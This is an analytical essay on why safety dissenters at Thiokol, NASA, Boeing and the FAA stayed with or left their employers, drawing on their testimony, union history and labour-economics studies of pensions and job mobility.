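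Refusing to sign is a partial exit, in which a person withdraws consent from one decision and keeps the job. As with a resignation, somebody else then has to take responsibility. But McDonald kept his access to NASA's managers and argued with them for another half hour. He gave them three reasons to postpone the launch: the O-rings, a storm that was battering the ships sent to recover the boosters, and ice on the launch pad. He added that he would not like to be the person explaining the launch to a board of inquiry. They told him that these were not his problems. He then waited by the fax machine, collected the recommendation he had refused to sign, and handed out copies. If he had just resigned, he could not have kept arguing, but he also would not have delivered the fax.

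This third option may help explain why resignations are so rare. An engineer who would feel guilty about approving a launch can avoid that guilt by refusing to sign, which is a much smaller sacrifice than quitting. Boisjoly had learned a similar rule more than twenty years earlier, when a quality manager told him never to sign off on a product he would not let his wife or children use. But only people who are asked to sign have this option. Boisjoly testified that nobody asked or polled him about the final recommendation, so he had no approval to withhold.

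Refusing to sign also has little force when someone else can sign instead. Kilminster signed in Utah, and his fax reached Florida at 11:27 p.m., about twelve minutes after the conference ended. McDonald's refusal could have stopped the launch only if the rules had required his signature in particular, which is doubtful. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign and that one would have been unusual, because Kilminster signed all the flight readiness documents.

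McDonald gave the refusal more weight as he retold it. In a lecture reported by The Commercial Dispatch, he said that he was the responsible officer, whose signature was required. LAist's *Remembering Allan McDonald* draws on a 2016 interview in which he called the refusal the smartest decision of his life. The article describes a choice between the astronauts' lives and his own job, career and comfortable life with his wife and four children. The early notes support his account of the refusal but do not mention his job or family. He was recording who had said what, so he may have thought of them without writing it down.

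The notes also show McDonald as less absolutely opposed to the launch than the later stories do. He expected his colleagues to return from their break with a limit of 40 degrees, and he accepted that nobody could name an exact temperature at which the seal would become unsafe. Just before the break, he commented on how the second O-ring would behave. He recorded the comment as part of a warning that cold was bad for both rings, but George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer on the call, testified that he had taken it as an argument for launching.

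### Testimony after the accident

McDonald was sitting at the back of a closed hearing on 10 February 1986 when Mulloy told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that everyone had concluded the temperature was no problem. McDonald recalled in 2016 that he thought this was about as deceiving as anything he had ever heard, and that he spoke up to say Thiokol had recommended against launching below 53 degrees. His 1986 testimony, which the commission heard again on 14 February, was more guarded, saying that Thiokol had changed its mind and that the data were not totally conclusive. The two accounts are compatible, but in 2016 he mainly told the bolder part.

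Boisjoly and Thompson testified too. Boisjoly then gave the commissioners his memos and activity reports, and on 25 February he contradicted his general manager, insisting that the engineers' original advice against the launch had been unanimous. He and Ebeling were also the two anonymous sources for National Public Radio's report on the launch decision. The engineers could still correct the record, and Boisjoly and McDonald wanted to help redesign the joint. Both aims gave them a reason to stay. In May, Boisjoly and McDonald used a conventional form of voice when they asked for a private meeting with Thiokol's three top executives to resolve tensions.

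In the *Closing Remarks* of his 1987 paper, Boisjoly said that he would testify again despite the consequences for himself, his family and his career, because otherwise he could not live with any self-respect. McDonald also saw candor as ordinary and honorable. He hated the word "whistleblower" and preferred "truth tellers", according to the U.S. Army's *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster*. These remarks explain well why the two men spoke, but not why they did so as employees, since an engineer could also keep his self-respect by resigning and then testifying.

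Boisjoly eventually left Thiokol. The company had sidelined him after he testified, and on 21 July 1986 he asked for extended sick leave. An author's note to his 1987 paper describes him as a former Thiokol engineer. He left after objecting publicly, but illness and ill-treatment came in between, so his departure was not a protest resignation in the usual sense. McDonald was also demoted, but Thiokol later put him in charge of redesigning the joints after members of Congress had threatened its NASA contracts. He called that work "the best therapy in the world".

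### Rodney Rocha and the e-mail he did not send

Rodney Rocha had about two weeks, compared with the Thiokol engineers' single evening. He learned of the foam strike the day after Columbia's launch. *The Insider Who Knew* (Levin, 2008) reports that he e-mailed shuttle managers to ask what they were doing about it. Nobody replied. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the damage-assessment team he helped to lead was in "a kind of organizational limbo". NASA had not set it up as a type of team defined in its procedures, so no program manager was responsible for it or obliged to act on its requests.

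The team met on Tuesday 21 January and agreed that it could not judge the damage without better pictures. Rocha wrote to managers in his own engineering directorate, asking whether they could "petition (beg)" for help from an outside agency, which meant military cameras or satellites. He wanted the head of engineering to take the matter to the shuttle program's leaders. Rocha (2011), in *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, reproduces the message but dates it 23 January, while Levin's account and a set of slides called *Mission out of Control* (2024) both date it 21 January. Rocha seems to have misremembered or miscopied the date.

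Rocha's request was narrower than Boisjoly's. He wanted a photograph that would have settled whether the wing had a hole in it, and he did not claim to know that it did. He objected that his managers wanted an answer but would not let him look, which he compared to having to judge a car accident by its sound without going to the window. He could get the photograph only through NASA.

According to the slides, the request failed over the next two days. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, cancelled a request to the Air Force for pictures. On 23 January Paul Shack, the shuttle chief engineer, declined to take Rocha's request forward, reportedly because he did not want to be a "Chicken Little". Around the middle of that week Rocha drafted an e-mail directly to senior officials in the shuttle program, calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He told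 Levin that his finger hovered over the send key, but he did not press it. He explained that a large organization has protocol and that there are managers one should inform first.

Rocha also didn't raise his concern in person at a management meeting of about 35 people on the eighth day of the mission. Amy Edmondson, who studies whether people feel safe to speak up at work, says in a lecture for HSTalks that he told a television interviewer after the accident that he just couldn't do it. He held one hand above his head to show Ham's position and the other near his lap to show his own. Her account is second-hand, but it agrees with what he told Levin, which was also that he hesitated because of rank.

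After leaving the e-mail unsent, Rocha kept raising his concerns in ways that did not require him to confront a senior manager directly. The following week he asked a colleague to approach the flight director about pictures, and shuttle managers again refused, calling the matter a dead issue. Worries that an overheated tire might explode also reached a safety official at NASA headquarters, but Rocha concedes that the e-mails on the subject were equivocal and confused their readers.

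By then Rocha felt alone and, he told Levin, "kind of crazy", as more of his colleagues decided that the shuttle would probably be all right. Rocha's 2011 study lists things people said in such disputes, including "You're not a team player", and refers to a "Rocha filter", the belief that he overstated problems. That reputation made it easy to discount his warnings in advance, as officials had discounted those of people who doubted the Vietnam War.

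Thomson's effectiveness trap does not quite fit Rocha, who never said he was saving his influence for a later occasion. In his study, he instead considers whether an engineer's duty ends once managers have accepted a risk. He thought his own did not, because he had signed the statement that the shuttle was ready to fly and believed that this responsibility continued after launch. But he also wrote that accepting risk is the managers' prerogative. Boisjoly had told the commission much the same thing seventeen years before Columbia was lost.

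Rocha's advice to other engineers does not mention resignation either. He lists supervisors, e-mails to senior managers, anonymous forms, an ombudsman and formal dissent with an appeal to the head of NASA. He was still at the Johnson Space Center when he wrote the list, more than eight years after the accident. He had told Levin that he regretted not having gone "to the very top", though he did not know whether it would have worked. He also said he was grieving the approaching end of the shuttle program. According to a newsletter by McBride-Wright, Columbia had been his first assignment, and he had crawled through it during its construction. This attachment is loyalty in Hirschman's sense, and it helps to explain why Rocha stayed and kept asking, even though it did not lead him to send the e-mail he had drafted.

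### How the motives compare with the five explanations

The table compares the engineers' own accounts with the five explanations for staying. "Stated" means the engineer expressed the idea in his own words, "implied" means something he said or did suggests it, and "absent" means none of the statements or actions described above suggest it.

| Engineer | Pension | Specialized skills | One-employer town | Professional identity | More good from inside |
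|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated | Stated |
| McDonald | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Thompson | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| Ebeling | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Rocha | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated | Stated |

Some of these codes rest on little evidence. Thompson's only entry comes from Boisjoly's description of his attempt to persuade the managers with a sketch. Ebeling's thirty years of guilt suggest that he had a theory of an engineer's duty, though he never set one out. The code for Rocha's belief in working from inside comes from advice he wrote in 2011, long after his own attempts had failed, that one person who stands up "may make a huge difference".

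Money and geography may have mattered despite the three columns of "absent". Boisjoly and Ebeling feared for their jobs when they spoke to the radio reporters, and McDonald later said that he had risked his. Fear of dismissal is a reason to keep quiet, but it is weak evidence that a pension or a shortage of other jobs kept them at Thiokol. There are hints that the town mattered. Ebeling and his daughter both depended on the company for a living, and Boisjoly's wife recalled a colleague who said he would leave his children on the Boisjolys' doorstep if everyone lost their jobs. But neither man gave this as his reason for staying.

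The clearest reason Boisjoly and Rocha gave for going no further, which is not among the five, was their belief that managers were entitled to make the final decision, even a bad one. That belief limits escalation, and it may also weaken the case for resigning, because an engineer who thinks he has done his duty by giving honest advice need not feel that he took part in the decision to ignore it. Yet both men kept suffering over the outcome, so the belief cannot have relieved them of much guilt.

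All five men explained why they spoke up, or why they stopped, more fully than why they kept their jobs. The commissioners asked about seals, temperatures and who had told whom. Journalists and students asked what it had been like to be right. These questions gave the men little reason to mention a mortgage, and a man who had stayed for the salary would have found it hard to say so to an audience thinking of the dead crew. The men also may not have known their own reasons for staying. Boisjoly could say with confidence that he wanted to fix the joint, but he could hardly have known whether he would have stayed if another company had offered him equally good work in the summer of 1985.

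## What the Boeing engineers said and did

Two Boeing dissenters left before the first 737 MAX crash: Curtis Ewbank, a flight-deck engineer, quit more than three years earlier, and Ed Pierson retired from the Renton factory three months earlier. Other Boeing engineers complained for years and kept their jobs. Boeing's record is therefore more mixed than NASA's or Thiokol's, since none of the best-known shuttle dissenters had left before the accident they feared.

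Seven whistleblowers from Boeing, the engine maker GE and the FAA contributed to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). By the time it appeared, five of them had left the employers they criticized. Three had retired, and Ewbank had quit, by his own account in protest. Dissenters in general probably leave less often than this group did, because people who no longer depend on an employer risk less by talking to a Senate committee. The MAX also took years to develop, so an engineer had time to object, fail to change anything and look for other work.

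### Curtis Ewbank, who left and came back

Ewbank joined Boeing in 2010, after a job designing launch sites at the Kennedy Space Center. He studied past crashes and used what he learned to improve the systems that tell pilots what an airplane is doing. Gates, Miletich and Kamb report in *Boeing whistleblower* (2019) that around 2014 he and several senior colleagues recommended six improvements, including a cross-check on sensor readings called synthetic airspeed. A vice president signed their memo. But managers twice rejected synthetic airspeed for the MAX, citing its cost and the extra training pilots might need, and the chief project engineer rejected it a third time. As far as the published accounts show, Ewbank did not take the dispute to the FAA or the press.

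He left in April 2015 and gave two written explanations, both after the crashes. In an internal ethics complaint in April 2019, he wrote that management had been squeezing the engineering budget and cared more about cost and schedule than about safety and quality. In a June 2020 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Gates quotes in *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*, he wrote that he had left "in protest of management actions to rationalize the poor design" of the airplane, and that he had not thought he could fulfill his duty as an engineer to protect the public in the environment his managers had created. He also recalled his manager telling him that people would have to die before Boeing changed things.

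The second explanation is stronger than the first, but the two are compatible. When Ewbank wrote the complaint, he was a Boeing employee addressing Boeing's investigators, and he said he feared retaliation. When he wrote the letter, he was on leave and addressing senators who were already critical of the company. He therefore had a reason to be milder in the complaint than in the letter. A resignation letter from 2015 would be better evidence than either document. He can't have left in protest against MCAS in the form that caused the crashes, because Boeing didn't make it depend on a single sensor until March 2016, eleven months later.

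He probably left mainly because of his objection, but he seems to have said nothing in public at the time. His departure was therefore a quiet exit until he turned it into a protest about five years later.

Other people who had worked on the MAX also left Boeing in 2015. They included Randy Mumaw, a psychologist who studied how pilots react to their instruments and had worked with Ewbank on the safety proposals, and Ray Craig, the MAX's chief pilot, who retired. Craig later called Ewbank very sharp and dedicated but disagreed with him, saying that safety had been paramount and that synthetic airspeed had not been as ready as its supporters thought. A list of that year's departures would not have distinguished someone who left over the airplane's safety from Craig, who defended it.

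Ewbank returned to Boeing in 2018 to work on a different airplane, the 777X. His online profile gives the month as November, shortly after the Lion Air crash, though he told the Senate that he returned and "quickly witnessed" the accidents he had tried to prevent. If the profile is right, only the second crash happened after his return, though he may have accepted the job before the first. His reasons for going back are harder to explain. Two possible reasons, both guesses, are that few companies employ engineers who design airliner flight decks and that he hoped a newer program would be better run.

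According to the Senate Commerce Committee, he began drafting his complaint after the Lion Air crash, partly to help Boeing examine what was wrong with its organization. He filed it on 29 April 2019, seven weeks after the Ethiopian crash and four days after Boeing's chief executive denied that there had been any "technical slip" in the airplane's design. Co-workers had told him privately that they were afraid to raise similar concerns. The Seattle Times published the complaint's contents that October, and Boeing then put him on leave. In June 2020 a company spokesman still described him as an employee in good standing. By December 2021 he had left for a second time, though whether this was also a protest is unclear.

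Ewbank spoke up while working at Boeing, gave up on the company and left, then came back and spoke up more forcefully. His first exit did not end his use of voice, and he made his most serious accusation as an employee after he returned.

### Ed Pierson's retirement

Pierson objected to the state of the factory rather than to a design, and he was quicker than Ewbank to bypass his superiors. On 9 June 2018 he skipped several levels of management and e-mailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 program. He asked Campbell to stop the production line so that overworked employees could finish the airplanes safely. He wrote that for the first time in his life he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing airplane.

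The two men met on 18 July. In *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019), his testimony to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Pierson recalled that Campbell told him he could not stop the line. Pierson replied that he had seen the military halt operations over smaller problems, and Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organization. Pierson retired on 1 August. Before leaving, he gave copies of the e-mails to several colleagues, hoping they would monitor the matter.

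In his testimony he called this a "voluntary retirement", but according to Briccetti's *Crisis Of Leadership* (2021), he said in an interview that year that safety concerns Boeing had not adequately answered were a primary reason for leaving. The timing supports this, since he left soon after Campbell refused him. But "a primary reason" allows for others. He had served 30 years in the Navy and ten at Boeing, and he told Briccetti that he had once missed his exit on the drive to work because he briefly fell asleep. He probably also had, or could expect, a military pension, which would have made leaving financially easier for him than for most of his colleagues.

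Pierson did most of his escalating after he retired. As an employee he had gone as far as the head of the 737 program and then stopped. Once retired, he had no salary to lose, but he had to go through the press office to reach his recent colleagues. After Lion Air flight 610 crashed, he spent weeks calling that office to ask for the employees helping the investigators. On 19 December he wrote to the chief executive, which led to several calls with Boeing's general counsel, and in February 2019 he wrote to the board of directors. After the second crash he went to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, and that December he testified to Congress.

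Boeing answered that Pierson's case showed how seriously it took its employees' concerns, because he had been able to meet the head of the program in person. It added that he had not given specific information about any defect. Pierson was arguing that tired people working out of sequence would make mistakes, and he wanted Boeing to stop the line to look for them. NASA had put Roger Boisjoly in a similar position when it asked him to quantify his worry about cold O-rings.

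### Sam Salehpour and others who stayed

Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer, objected to the way Boeing joined sections of the 787's fuselage. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) wrote to Boeing that a whistleblower, then unnamed, had reported problems internally in 2021 and 2022, and that the whistleblower's lawyer had written to the FAA in January 2024. In public testimony that April, Salehpour said he had pressed his case for three years, in memos that reached a senior director and a vice president. Rogelberg reports in *Boeing whistleblower says he was told 'frankly, to shut up'* (2024) that Salehpour's managers told him not to create delays.

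Salehpour testified that his boss stopped inviting him to team meetings and then offered him a "new job" on the 777. Such a transfer takes a dissenter away from the problem without a resignation that outsiders might notice. Boeing also removed an engineer who was authorized to certify designs on the FAA's behalf from the MAX program, according to The Herald's *Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues* (2019).

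The treatment Salehpour described would have driven many people out. He said his boss called his personal number and berated him for 40 minutes at a time. He found a nail in a new tire and suspected that somebody at work had put it there, though he had no proof. He was still receiving psychological help when he testified. Rogelberg writes that Salehpour remained a Boeing employee only because his lawyer had gone through a whistleblower protection program. Salehpour did not say why he wanted to stay.

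Ewbank in 2015 and Pierson in 2018 did not have the legal protection that Salehpour had. Congress extended federal whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers in December 2020, in a law that drew partly on what Ewbank and Pierson had told the Senate Commerce Committee. Such a law makes speaking up less risky but does little to make leaving easier or harder, so it should encourage people to stay and speak. Salehpour did stay and speak, but a single case can't show that the law was the reason.

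Martin Bickeboeller stayed even longer, most of that time without the new law. He joined Boeing in 1987 and rose to Technical Fellow, a senior engineering rank. In 2008 he began complaining that suppliers were sending 787 parts that did not meet requirements. He went to the ethics office, the chief engineer and the chief technology officer. In 2014 he went to the FAA, which confirmed his allegations and required Boeing to correct the problems. He said Boeing retaliated against him. In October 2021 he filed another complaint with the FAA because he believed the violations had continued, and he was still working at Boeing that December.

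Bickeboeller had an unusually good reason to believe that voice could work, because a regulator had once agreed with him. He also avoided Thomson's effectiveness trap, because for thirteen years he used whatever influence he had instead of saving it.

### Joe Jacobsen at the regulator

Joe Jacobsen worked as an engineer at Boeing from 1984 to 1995 and then moved to the FAA. He first heard of MCAS on 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, so he could not have objected to it while Boeing was designing it. Within days he learned that MCAS relied on one sensor, and he told three FAA managers that this was a serious design flaw. After the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, he attended a meeting about an internal report that defended the original certification, and he said there that the certification had been done improperly. He then worked on recertifying the airplane.

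On 8 February 2021, Jacobsen went outside the agency and wrote to the parents of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old who had died on the Ethiopian flight. He later told the Senate that he had seen the families' anger and grief and wanted them to know the true story instead of the one Boeing and the FAA were telling. He retired in March and, according to Goglia, gave interviews to The Seattle Times that month. He has since worked as an unpaid safety advocate, mostly for the victims' families.

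Jacobsen explained why he wrote the letter, but he did not present his retirement as a protest. He had been at the FAA for about 26 years, and the simplest explanation is an ordinary retirement. Being close to retirement may still have made the letter easier to write, because a poor assignment or a missed promotion hardly matters to an engineer who will be gone in a month. His colleague Michael Collins had already retired, in July 2018 after more than 29 years at the FAA, when he first met the Senate committee's staff in January 2020. Another FAA engineer, Mike Dostert, sent his criticisms to the government's inspectors in July 2020 and was still in his job when the committee published its findings.

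### What the engineers' union carried

Boeing's engineers could also object together. In 1944 they had founded the organization now called the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA). As Rieder recounts in *SPEEA Union (Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace)* (2000), they shied away from the idea of a union because many felt a trade union could not properly represent professionals. SPEEA struck once in its first 55 years, for a day. At nine in the morning on 9 February 2000, its members walked out, some in the middle of a meeting with the FAA. More than 17,000 of the 22,000 employees it represented joined the strike, which lasted 40 days.

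A strike has some of the force of exit, but the strikers expected to return to their jobs, so each gave up some weeks' pay instead of a career at Boeing. The threat was credible because Boeing could not quickly replace 17,000 engineers and technicians. A single engineer who resigned over a design would have lost far more and put much less pressure on the company.

The immediate cause of the strike was money. Boeing had given its machinists a bonus and free medical coverage but offered the engineers neither. In Braham's *Prideless In Seattle* (2000), the strikers also cited management's declining respect for their skills as one of their main reasons. In interviews for KNKX's *Boeing engineers' strike in 2000 casts shadow over current talks* (2013), union leaders blamed a cost-cutting culture they thought had come with Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas. A new vice president had told the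 engineers that they were no longer at the center of the universe. Stan Sorscher, who led the union's negotiators, took him to mean that anyone who disliked this was welcome to leave.

The strikers won most of what they had asked for. CBS News reported that Boeing dropped its demand that they pay part of their health premiums. The Communications Workers of America, a union that had helped the strikers, reported raises of at least 9 percent over three years and bonuses of $2,500. Boeing also promised the engineers a say in the company's future. The Herald's *SPEEA's influence has grown since 2000 strike* (2010) reports that SPEEA's membership grew from 42 percent to more than 65 percent of the workers it represented.

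The engineers found it harder to win a say in the company's future than to win more money. Boeing later outsourced much of the 787's design and production, against the wishes of many engineers. Sorscher recalled that during the strike a large investor added up the union's demands and said he lost that much in rounding errors every day. Boeing could afford to concede that much. Stopping a production line or retraining thousands of pilots would have cost far more, and union members could not have settled such a dispute by compromising on a figure.

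The strike also led to exits. In KNKX's *Did the Boeing engineers' strike of 2000 succeed in the long run?*, Hank Queen, the vice president in charge of the workforce, remembered talented people "jumping ship left and right" after it ended. One, a friend who had worked at Boeing for 25 years, called him in tears and resigned. Sorscher said people were frustrated because the atmosphere had not changed despite their apparent victory. Hirschman's theory predicts such exits when voice disappoints. Queen spent years asking employees what they needed, and a 2006 survey then found more trust and commitment than in 2000.

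None of the strikers' demands in these accounts concerned a particular safety problem, though some who wanted more say in their work may have been thinking of quality. The union also played no part in the best-known MAX cases. Ewbank used Boeing's internal ethics system, and Pierson could not have turned to SPEEA because it did not represent managers. In 2019 a former authorized representative who had worked on the MAX told The Herald that engineers in that role had "nobody supporting them".

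SPEEA took up a safety dispute in 2024. According to SPEEA (2024), two members serving as authorized representatives had insisted in 2022 that Boeing reconsider earlier engineering work on the 777 and 787 in light of new FAA advice. Bloomberg News' *Boeing Retaliated Against Workers for Raising Concerns in 2022, Union Says* (2024) reports that they prevailed after almost six months and Boeing redid the analysis, but that both then received identical negative evaluations. One of them quit over how Boeing had treated him or her. Boeing said its investigators had interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of retaliation.

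The engineer who quit left after winning the technical argument, which is the reverse of what one would expect from someone who resigns because nobody listens. The complaint was about punishment for speaking up. SPEEA mainly wanted the incident report that Boeing had sent to the FAA, so that it could appeal on behalf of the engineer who had stayed. It filed a refusal-to-bargain charge with the National Labor Relations Board and withdrew it that August, according to the docket in NLRB's *The Boeing Company* (2024). The withdrawal does not show who was right, because unions withdraw charges for many reasons, including private settlements.

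In the same month that it filed the charge, SPEEA (2024) described its proposal for a protected program in which engineers could report safety concerns, and complained that Boeing's counterproposal would severely restrict the program. SPEEA's *2026 Prof and Tech Contract Summary* (2026) lists an agreement with Boeing similar to an Aviation Safety Action Program, which lets airline employees report safety problems with some protection from punishment. Ewbank had requested a related change in his complaint. He wanted a panel of independent experts, instead of company lawyers, to judge ethical concerns about designs.

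### The five explanations applied to Boeing

The table uses the same codes as the one for the shuttle engineers. Its entries show where a motive favored leaving or changed over time.

| Person | Pension | Specialized skills | One-employer town | Professional identity | More good from inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewbank | Absent | Implied | Absent | Stated, as a reason to leave | Rejected in 2015, implied in 2019 |
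| Pierson | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated, as a reason to speak | Implied until July 2018 |
| Salehpour | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| Jacobsen | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated, as a reason to speak | Implied |

The code for Ewbank's skills is based only on his return to Boeing for similar work. Pierson identified professionally as a naval officer who had commanded a squadron, and he cited that background when he warned Campbell. Jacobsen told the Senate that he had spent almost 40 years trying to eliminate aviation accidents. Salehpour's one entry is based on his three years of internal warnings.

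Boisjoly and Rocha felt a professional duty to keep warning people, and both stayed. Ewbank appealed to the same duty to protect the public but concluded that he could not fulfill it at Boeing. A strong sense of professional duty therefore does not predict whether an engineer will stay. Much depends on whether he still thinks the job allows him to fulfill that duty, and Ewbank had seen managers refuse the same proposal three times.

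Pensions don't come up in any of the four accounts, but they could still have influenced the departure dates. Pierson and Jacobsen both retired, and people often choose a retirement date with a pension in mind. If someone lost faith in his employer but waited two years to qualify for full benefits, his later account and the company's files would look much like those of someone who had reached the end of his career.

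## Labour-market evidence on pensions, specialized skills and one-employer towns

None of the shuttle or Boeing engineers gave a pension, a shortage of other jobs or a house as his reason for staying, but these may still have influenced them. Labour economists have measured how much people lose by leaving a job, and how much more often they leave when the loss is smaller.

### How a pension penalizes leaving

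Suppose an engineer is 45, has worked for her employer for 20 years and earns $60,000. Her defined-benefit pension pays 1.5 percent of final salary for each year of service, starting at 65. If she leaves now, her 20 years entitle her to 30 percent of $60,000, or $18,000 a year. If she stays and her pay grows by 4 percent a year, she will earn about $131,500 at 65. The same 20 years will then be worth 30 percent of that, or about $39,400 a year.

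She would lose pension income even if she found a new job with the same salary, raises and pension plan. Her next 20 years of work would earn her a pension of $39,400 a year, the same as if she had stayed, but the pension from her first 20 years would still be based on what she earned at 45. Her pensions would total about $57,400 a year instead of $78,900, a loss of about $21,400 for every year of her retirement. Economists call this feature of pensions *backloading*, because so much of the value arrives late in a career.

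The loss looks smaller to her at 45 when interest rates are higher. If she expects to draw the pension for 20 years, the missing $21,400 a year is worth roughly $130,000 today if savings earn 4 percent, but less than $50,000 if they earn 8 percent.

The penalty also changes over a career. An employee loses her whole pension if she leaves before it has *vested*, meaning before she has served long enough to keep it. The table applies the same invented plan to four engineers who each earn $60,000 when they leave.

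| Age and service | Yearly pension if she leaves | Value of the same years if she stays to 65 | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, with 5 years, not vested | $0 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| 45, with 5 years, vested | $4,500 | $9,900 | $5,400 |
| 45, with 20 years | $18,000 | $39,400 | $21,400 |
| 60, with 35 years | $31,500 | $38,300 | $6,800 |

Engineers with long service who are still far from retirement lose the most in pension benefits by quitting. *The Pension Cost of Changing Jobs* found the same pattern among workers surveyed in May 1983. The loss was generally greatest between ages 35 and 54, at about half a year's earnings, and tended to be high in manufacturing. A loss of that size is serious for a family with a mortgage, but not ruinous.

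### How strongly pensions hold people in their jobs

At first sight, pensions seem to strongly discourage workers from leaving their employers. In *Pensions, Efficiency Wages, and Job Mobility*, Gustman and Steinmeier (1987) studied 558 American men aged 30 to 50 in 1978. Over the next five years, more than 91 percent of those with pensions stayed with their employer, compared with about 44 percent of those without.

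But jobs with pensions were also better in other ways, and higher wages accounted for most of the difference in compensation. Men who left them took an average cut of 17 percent in total compensation, while men who left jobs without pensions gained about 17 percent. Some of the first group had probably been laid off, which would exaggerate the contrast. Gustman and Steinmeier then estimated what would happen if employers replaced each pension with one of equal value that built up evenly over a career. The share of men changing jobs within five years rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 percent. When they instead removed the entire compensation advantage of pension jobs, the share rose to 52.3 percent. They acknowledged that this last figure is imprecise, but even if the true effect were half as large, the level of compensation would still matter far more than backloading.

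Allen, Clark and McDermed had reached a different answer, estimating that backloading reduced job changing by 18.6 percentage points over seven years in one sample and by 8.1 points over five years in another. Gustman and Steinmeier objected that people with a large pension to lose usually also earn more than other employers would pay them, so unless a study separates the two, its estimate of the pension's effect will include the effect of the pay. In the first sample, a pension loss of $1,000 appeared to discourage people from leaving as much as an extra $3 an hour in pay, which would add up to about $100,000 by retirement. Employees seem unlikely to weigh the two equally, so the objection seems right on this point.

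People who dislike changing jobs may look for employers with traditional pensions, which makes it hard to tell whether the pensions themselves keep people from leaving. Goda, Jones and Manchester (2013), in *Retirement Plan Type and Employee Mobility*, could separate this self-selection from the effect of the plan because the employer they studied gave its staff a choice. Employees who made no choice moved to a portable savings account if they were under 45 and kept the traditional pension if they were older. Those just either side of 45 are otherwise much alike, so comparing them shows the effect of the plan. More mobile employees tended to choose the portable plan, but the portable plan itself made people less likely to leave, the opposite of what backloading predicts.

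One possible reason is that employees place little value on a pension they find hard to understand. IZA World of Labor's review *Retirement plan type and worker mobility* describes teachers who could buy extra pension benefits and valued each additional dollar of them at about 20 cents of current pay. If the engineer in the example values her pension similarly, the $21,400 will be a much weaker reason to stay than the calculation implies.

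Two recent studies used changes in the law that affected some government employees but not others very like them. Kim and Wroblewski, in *From Pensions to Personnel*, examined a reform that gave federal employees hired from January 1984 a smaller pension and more portable savings. Congress settled the details only in 1986 and applied them retroactively, so the first employees under the new system did not know when they were hired what benefits they would get. Records covering up to 35 years show little difference in departures between the two groups during their first 15 years of service. Between 15 and 30 years, however, employees with the smaller pension were about 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to have left, and the difference was 3 to 5 points among the more productive.

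A 2005 Rhode Island law reduced the promised benefits of teachers and state employees with less than ten years' service. Quinby and Wettstein (2019) calculated in *Do Deferred Benefit Cuts for Current Employees Increase Separation?* that a typical member of this group lost 43 percent of the lifetime value of those benefits. Departures rose by only 2.4 percentage points, or about an eighth of the usual rate. Part of this increase may have come from anger at the state or doubt that it would keep its remaining promises.

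Other studies found that pensions had less effect on whether employees left. Hernaes, Piggott and colleagues used national register data from three periods in *Labour Mobility, Pension Portability and the Lack of Lock-In Effects* and found that the pension an employee stood to gain or lose had a weak effect or none on job changes. *Pension Structure and Employee Turnover* found little evidence that a partly portable plan in Washington State increased departures.

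The better-designed studies suggest that weakening a pension changes the decisions of a few employees in a hundred. Engineers may be more responsive than average, since Kim and Wroblewski found the largest effects among people with good prospects elsewhere. But an effect of this size can't explain why almost every known shuttle dissenter stayed until after the accident. These studies also measured ordinary job changes, most of which had nothing to do with conscience. An engineer who thinks a launch may kill seven people has a much stronger reason to leave than a clerk with a slightly better offer, so the same pension should be less likely to keep the engineer from quitting.

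### What the dissenters had at stake

The pension explanation fits Roger Boisjoly least well. He joined Thiokol in 1980 and had worked there for about five and a half years by January 1986. Federal law at the time let a private employer require ten years of service before a pension vested. Later in 1986, Congress cut the usual maximum to five years, effective in 1989. If Thiokol's plan required the full ten years, Boisjoly had no vested pension yet. By leaving, he would have lost a few years' worth of benefits, as in the first row of the table, which is less than half of what the engineer with 20 years would lose.

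Allan McDonald had far more to lose by leaving. He had worked for Thiokol since 1959 and was in his late forties, close to the age when the penalty for leaving is greatest. Bob Ebeling was about 59, and most of the penalty has usually gone by that age. All three men opposed the launch and were still at Thiokol when Challenger was lost, although leaving would have cost them very different amounts.

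Curtis Ewbank was still in his twenties when he first left Boeing, after about the same length of service as Boisjoly. Gates and colleagues put his total service at under six years, including his second period there. His departure fits the pension explanation well, since he had little to lose, but Boisjoly also had little to lose and stayed. Pensions therefore probably don't explain the difference between them, though age, family and the work itself may.

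Boeing's later dissenters provide another test, because the company had frozen its pensions. In a *hard freeze*, employees keep the pension they have earned but stop earning more. If the engineer's employer froze her plan when she was 45, her first 20 years would be worth $18,000 a year whether she left or stayed. The only remaining pension penalty for leaving would be the loss of any bonus for reaching an early-retirement age while still employed there. Boeing imposed a hard freeze on its non-union employees at the start of 2016 and on the engineers represented by SPEEA at the end of 2018.

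| Dissenter | Service at the time | Likely pension penalty for leaving | Course taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly | About 5½ years in January 1986 | Small | Stayed and spoke |
| McDonald | About 26 years in January 1986 | Large | Stayed and spoke |
| Ewbank | About 5 years in April 2015 | Small | Spoke, then left |
| Pierson | 10 years in August 2018 | Little or none after the freeze | Spoke, then retired |
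| Bickeboeller | About 34 years in October 2021 | Little or none after the freeze | Stayed and spoke |

Ed Pierson, a manager, retired more than two years after the pension freeze for non-union staff. Martin Bickeboeller and Sam Salehpour were still working at Boeing and complaining after both freezes. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the prospect of a growing pension probably didn't keep Bickeboeller and Salehpour there.

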